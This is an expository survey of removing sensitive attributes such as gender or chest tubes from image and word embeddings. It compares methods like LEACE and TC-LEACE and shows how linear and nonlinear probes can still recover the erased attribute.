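The exclusive-or of task and attribute is 1 when exactly one of two statements is true (here, "is a nurse" and "is a man") and 0 otherwise. Half of the women have a 1 and so do half of the men, so the number is independent of gender. But anyone who knows from a caption that the person is a nurse can tell the person's gender from the number with certainty. He and colleagues use the same construction to show that independence overall does not imply independence within classes.

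The example requires the reader to learn the profession from a source other than the embedding. If the embedding also revealed the profession exactly, the reader could recover gender from the embedding alone, so gender and the embedding would no longer be independent.

He et al. call this kind of disclosure conditional leakage, meaning that the embedding contains information about the attribute beyond what the permitted task label reveals. They distinguish it from imputation, which is guessing the attribute from the task label. In their set of chest X-rays, the task is to detect a collapsed lung and the sensitive attribute is whether the patient has a chest tube. About 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. Someone who knew only the diagnosis could therefore rank the patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.89, no matter what information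 was removed from the embedding.

An embedding can be independent of the attribute within each class but not overall. For example, an embedding that contained only the diagnosis would contain no information about the tube beyond what the diagnosis provides, but it would fail even linear guardedness because the diagnosis and the tube are correlated.

He and colleagues proved that the two goals conflict whenever a two-valued task and a two-valued attribute are associated. Suppose a linear score averages 1 for images with collapsed lungs and 0 for other images, whether or not the patient has a tube. Its average is then 0.88 for patients with a tube and 0.11 for the rest. Linear guardedness requires these two averages to be equal. To close the gap of 0.77, an edit must either make the average scores for the two diagnoses equal or make the score depend on the tube among patients with the same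 diagnosis. The same conflict arises under full independence, where an embedding that retains any information about the diagnosis must also have conditional leakage.

An edit can instead target leakage within classes. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues noticed that a set of biographies might hide gender overall but reveal it among nurses, so in some experiments they trained each INLP classifier on people from a single profession. TC-LEACE, by He and colleagues, adapts LEACE to the same purpose. It finds the difference between the average embeddings of the attribute's two groups within each of the two task classes, then removes both differences, which takes at most two directions. Among patients who share a diagnosis, every linear score then has the same average for those with and without a tube, though a nonlinear classifier may still tell the two groups apart.

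## How much of the attribute can still be recovered

Experiments are needed to determine how well a nonlinear classifier can still recover an erased attribute. Researchers usually train a new probe on the edited embeddings and measure how well it predicts the attribute. An influential early example used word embeddings.

### Gender in debiased word embeddings

Bolukbasi and colleagues deleted the gender direction from words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether the other directions still contained the stereotype. They labelled each word as male-biased or female-biased by its original position along the deleted direction.

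After the debiasing, a nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words labelled 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy, compared with 98.3% before. The stereotype could also be recovered without labels. A clustering algorithm split the 1,000 most biased words into two groups that matched the labels for 92.5% of the words.

Deleting one direction hardly changes how similar most words are to each other. "Nurse" stays close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", which are stereotyped the same way, so a word's neighbours still indicate its original bias. The correlation between that bias and the share of male-biased words among its neighbours fell only from 0.74 to 0.69. The classification and clustering tests used the most biased words, so accuracy on ordinary words would probably be lower.

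### LEACE on CelebA

He and colleagues ran a much larger test on image embeddings. They used 85 pairs of CelebA attributes, such as smiling and high cheekbones. In each pair, one attribute was the permitted task and the other was to be hidden. They took embeddings from CLIP, SigLIP and two vision-only encoders, DINOv2 and MAE, and used LEACE to erase the second attribute.

The test assumes an attacker who knows the attribute for some of the released images and wants to infer it for the rest. The researchers fitted LEACE on photographs of one set of people, trained the attacker's classifiers on a second set and tested them on a third. The classifiers were a logistic regression and an MLP with two hidden layers.

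On the data used to fit LEACE, a linear probe had an AUROC of exactly 0.5, as it must. On new people, linear probes scored 0.538 to 0.554, depending on the encoder, while small neural networks (MLPs) scored 0.863 to 0.903. LEACE therefore hid the attributes fairly well from linear probes but not from MLPs.

To measure conditional leakage, He and colleagues also gave the attacker the true task label and scored it only on comparisons between images with the same label. The table gives the result for the better of the two attackers, as chosen on validation data. The last column is the attacker's remaining advantage over chance, as a share of its advantage with unedited embeddings:

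| Encoder | AUROC within task classes, after LEACE | Leakage remaining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.900 | 96.3 |
| SigLIP | 0.899 | 95.5 |
| DINOv2 | 0.895 | 97.3 |
| MAE | 0.860 | 91.5 |

Most of this leakage is nonlinear. A linear attacker given CLIP embeddings and the task label scored only 0.579 on average, and 0.619 on the one-third of pairs whose task and attribute were most strongly associated.

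These results do not apply directly to text-based edits of CLIP's joint space, because He and colleagues took CLIP's vectors before the final linear layer that maps them into that space. This layer reduces 768 coordinates to 512 and may discard some information about the attribute. SigLIP has no separate layer of this kind, so its score of 0.899 is more relevant, although the researchers did not rescale its vectors to length 1.

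LEACE learns from labelled images, while a text projection uses only prompts. A text projection generally leaves the two groups with different mean embeddings, so the attribute should usually be at least as easy to recover as after LEACE. This is an inference, because the study did not test text projections.

### Why leakage within classes remains

The conflict between hiding an attribute overall and hiding it within classes applies to whole embeddings as well as single scores. In the example with collapsed lungs and chest tubes, let $z$ be 1 for patients with a tube and 0 for the rest. The covariance between the embedding $x$ and $z$ has parts from within each diagnosis and a part from the difference between diagnoses:

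$$\text{Cov}(x,z) = (1-q)\,c_0 + q\,c_1 + q(1-q)(\rho_1-\rho_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0).$$

The subscript 1 refers to patients with a collapsed lung and 0 to the rest. The share of patients with a collapsed lung is $q$. Within each group, $c$ is the covariance between the embedding and $z$, $\rho$ is the share of patients with a tube, and $\mu$ is the mean embedding.

Linear guardedness makes the left side zero. The last term on the right is zero only if tubes are equally common in both diagnoses or both diagnoses have the same mean embedding. Tubes are much more common among patients with collapsed lungs, and a linear classifier can detect a collapsed lung only if the mean embeddings differ. If they do, the last term is not zero. The terms with $c_0$ and $c_1$ must then cancel it, so at least one of them is nonzero. Within that diagnosis, patients with a tube have a different mean embedding from patients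 without one, and a linear probe can use the difference to detect tubes.

Take the score that is 1 for a collapsed lung and 0 otherwise, whose average is 0.77 higher for patients with a tube. Subtracting 0.77 from the score of everyone with a tube makes the averages equal:

| | Tube | No tube |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 0.23 | 1 |
| No collapsed lung | −0.77 | 0 |

Among patients with the same diagnosis, the original score gave no information about who had a tube. With the new score, anyone who knows the diagnosis can tell with certainty whether the patient has one. The edit also makes a collapsed lung harder to detect in patients with tubes, because patients with both score 0.23, close to the 0 of patients with neither.

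Even when the task and the attribute are unrelated, a linear probe can still recover some of the attribute within a class after LEACE, because LEACE deletes only one direction and the attribute may lie along a different direction in each class. Neither argument explains the MLP's success on CelebA, because both concern only linear probes.

### Chest tubes and collapsed lungs

He and colleagues tested erasure on 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. Their main encoder was RAD-DINO, which learned from chest X-rays without text. They compared LEACE with TC-LEACE, their variant that removes the attribute's average difference within each diagnosis. All figures are AUROCs:

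| What the probe predicts | Unedited | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, all patients | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, within diagnoses | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Tube, within diagnoses, linear attacker | 0.822 | 0.606 | 0.624 |
| Collapsed lung, linear probe | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

The second row shows that the embeddings still contain information about tubes beyond what the diagnosis provides. A hospital could easily miss this by looking only at the first row, because the AUROC of 0.804 after LEACE is lower than the 0.886 obtained by predicting tubes from the diagnosis alone.

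LEACE also made collapsed lungs much harder for a linear probe to detect, particularly in patients with tubes, as in the example with scores. TC-LEACE avoided most of that loss of detection without increasing leakage within diagnoses by more than the study's margin. The MLP lost little accuracy with either method, so most of the information about the diagnosis was still in the embeddings.

The linear leakage predicted by the proof was small here. When the researchers fitted LEACE on the same embeddings they released, the linear attacker scored 0.564 among patients without a collapsed lung and 0.530 among those with one. TC-LEACE lowered these scores to 0.502 and 0.483. Much of the 0.606 in the table therefore came from applying LEACE to new patients. Even when TC-LEACE was fitted on the released embeddings, an MLP attacker still scored 0.655.

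Another method, post-hoc orthogonalization, increased the leakage. It subtracts the average difference between the groups from each embedding according to its label, much like the subtraction of 0.77 above. With BiomedCLIP, a CLIP-style model for medical images, it raised the MLP attacker's score within diagnoses from 0.803 to 0.946.

The X-ray results cover only one pair of labels, and only 170 images show a tube without a collapsed lung. On CelebA, TC-LEACE removed about two thirds of the linear task loss that came from comparing images across attribute groups, but only for the most strongly associated pairs. Across all 85 pairs, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

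### Probes in the joint space

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a single-layer classifier predicted gender from unedited CLIP embeddings of CelebA images with an F1 score of about 0.99. A direct test of text-based removal would remove the direction between two contrasting text embeddings from the image embeddings, then train linear and nonlinear probes on the result. Published tests of this kind are hard to find.

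Two related measurements do not show how much of the attribute can still be recovered. Lian and colleagues define attribute leakage as the length of an embedding's component along the text directions that their method targets. Projecting out those directions completely makes this length zero by definition, even if other directions still encode the attribute. *SANER* (2024) fed projected text embeddings to an image generator, which produced pictures of men for the prompt "A photo of a female doctor". The generator evidently could not use whatever gender information remained, but a probe trained on the projected embeddings might still recover it.

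The closest evidence comes from edits that use labelled images. Zhao and colleagues, who introduced SPD, and Park and colleagues, who introduced IsoAct, both edited 512-dimensional CLIP ViT-B/32 embeddings of FairFace photographs. They then trained linear probes on the result:

| Study | Embeddings (probe accuracy in %) | Gender | Race | Age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Unedited | 94.7 | 71.4 | 60.2 |
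| Zhao and colleagues | SFID | 94.0 | 70.9 | 59.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues | SPD, 1 direction | 92.9 | 71.5 | 60.2 |
| Zhao and colleagues | SPD, 5 directions | 67.7 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | SPD, 10 directions | 59.3 | 19.1 | 29.6 |
| Park and colleagues | Unedited | 77.2 | 39.7 | 29.9 |
| Park and colleagues | SFID | 76.1 | 39.9 | 29.7 |
| Park and colleagues | SPD | 54.8 | 16.1 | 18.6 |
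| Park and colleagues | IsoAct | 65.7 | 20.3 | 13.2 |
| Park and colleagues | Chance (shuffled labels) | 50.1 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

Deleting the single direction that a gender classifier had learned from labels lowered accuracy by less than 2 points. Deleting a direction defined by a single text contrast would probably leave gender about as easy to recover, unless that direction were almost parallel to the difference between the mean image embeddings of men and women.

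Park and colleagues' results look better for race and age, but their probes were weak even before the embeddings were edited. On unedited embeddings, their gender probe reached 77.2%, while Zhao and colleagues' probe reached 94.7% with the same CLIP model and dataset. Park and colleagues used only 3,500 training images, which may explain part of the difference. A weak probe can score close to chance even when a better one could still recover the attribute.

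IsoAct probably did worse on gender because it edited one direction that separates men from women, and that direction may not match the difference between their means. Park and colleagues also chose each method's settings to balance removal against search accuracy, so the table does not show the most that each method can remove.

All the probes in the table are linear, so even accuracy near chance would not rule out nonlinear recovery of the kind He and colleagues achieved with MLPs.

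### When a probe finds nothing

*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) compared three kinds of probe on unedited embeddings from six medical models. For race, nearest-neighbour classifiers, which label an image by its most similar training images, had AUROCs of only 0.53 to 0.62. Linear probes ranged from 0.45 to 0.82, and MLPs from 0.67 to 0.80.

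For one model, BioViL, the nearest-neighbour classifier scored 0.54 at predicting race and the linear probe scored 0.45, while the MLP scored 0.70. Someone using only the first two would have concluded that race was absent from the embeddings. Two-dimensional plots of the embeddings also showed no clear separation by race, sex or age, although probes could predict all three.

A more flexible probe can also fail where a simpler one succeeds. In *From Measurement to Mitigation*, George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tried to remove identity, the information that reveals that two photographs show the same person. For each of 320 people, they averaged the embeddings of that person's photographs, then deleted the 192 directions along which these averages varied most. They then trained probes to match photographs of the same person and tested them on 80 other people, with the threshold set to accept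 about one in 10,000 pairs of different people as matches.

On CLIP embeddings of CelebA photographs, the linear probe matched 19.8% of same-person pairs before the removal and 13.0% after it, so identity information remained. The MLP's rate fell from 26.9% to 0.5%. An MLP can approximate a linear probe, so its near-zero rate is probably due to poor training or a badly placed threshold.

The exact rates are also uncertain, because the test contained only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure an error rate of one in 10,000. In another table in the paper, for nominally the same linear test but with fewer repetitions, the rate fell from 7.3% to 3.5%. On a second face dataset, VGGFace2, the linear rate fell from 14.1% to 2.3%. For comparison, a dedicated face-recognition model matched 94% of same-person pairs on CelebA.

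### Recoverable information and the classifier's use of it

Sourget and colleagues object to probe results like their own because a classifier need not use every attribute an embedding contains. MLPs predicted patients' sex from the embeddings with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.97, yet zero-shot disease detection seemed to work about equally well for men and women.

The objection is strong for a fixed zero-shot classifier. Each class score is a dot product with a fixed text embedding, so linear probe results are more relevant than MLP results. But even a linear probe is trained with its own weights, which may differ greatly from the classifier's. Comparing the classifier's scores and errors between groups is the direct way to check for bias.

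Recovering an attribute from an embedding is not enough to show that a classifier uses it. Sourget and colleagues compared how well six models detected collapsed lungs in X-rays with and without chest tubes. Five did better when the tube was present, which suggests that they use the tube to detect the collapse. But lungs that need a tube may also be easier to recognise as collapsed.

Data from He and colleagues support the same suspicion. On unedited embeddings, the linear probe for collapsed lungs ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.909. Ranking them by a perfect diagnosis of collapsed lung would reach only 0.886, so the probe's score appears to contain information about the tube itself.

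The main reply to the objection is that people store and reuse embeddings, so whoever edits them can't ensure that every later model will be linear. George and colleagues describe companies that keep image embeddings in search indexes to find duplicates and detect identity fraud. Privacy rules or internal policies prevent many such companies from using face recognition. Hospitals can share embeddings instead of X-rays, and each recipient then trains its own model.

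A model trained on the embeddings can pick up the attribute without being trained to look for it. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that learns to screen résumés from biased hiring records. Even after the gender direction is removed, the classifier can learn to favour men by relying on other words stereotypically associated with them.

The right test therefore depends on what other people can access. If a photo library keeps its embeddings private and offers only searches with fixed text prompts, testing the search results is more informative than training an MLP. If it releases the embeddings, someone could realistically train an MLP to recover the attribute. For such releases, He and colleagues recommend testing whether nonlinear attackers can recover the attribute within each task class. Since neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE stops those attackers, they also suggest nonlinear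 erasure within classes, access restrictions or data-use agreements.
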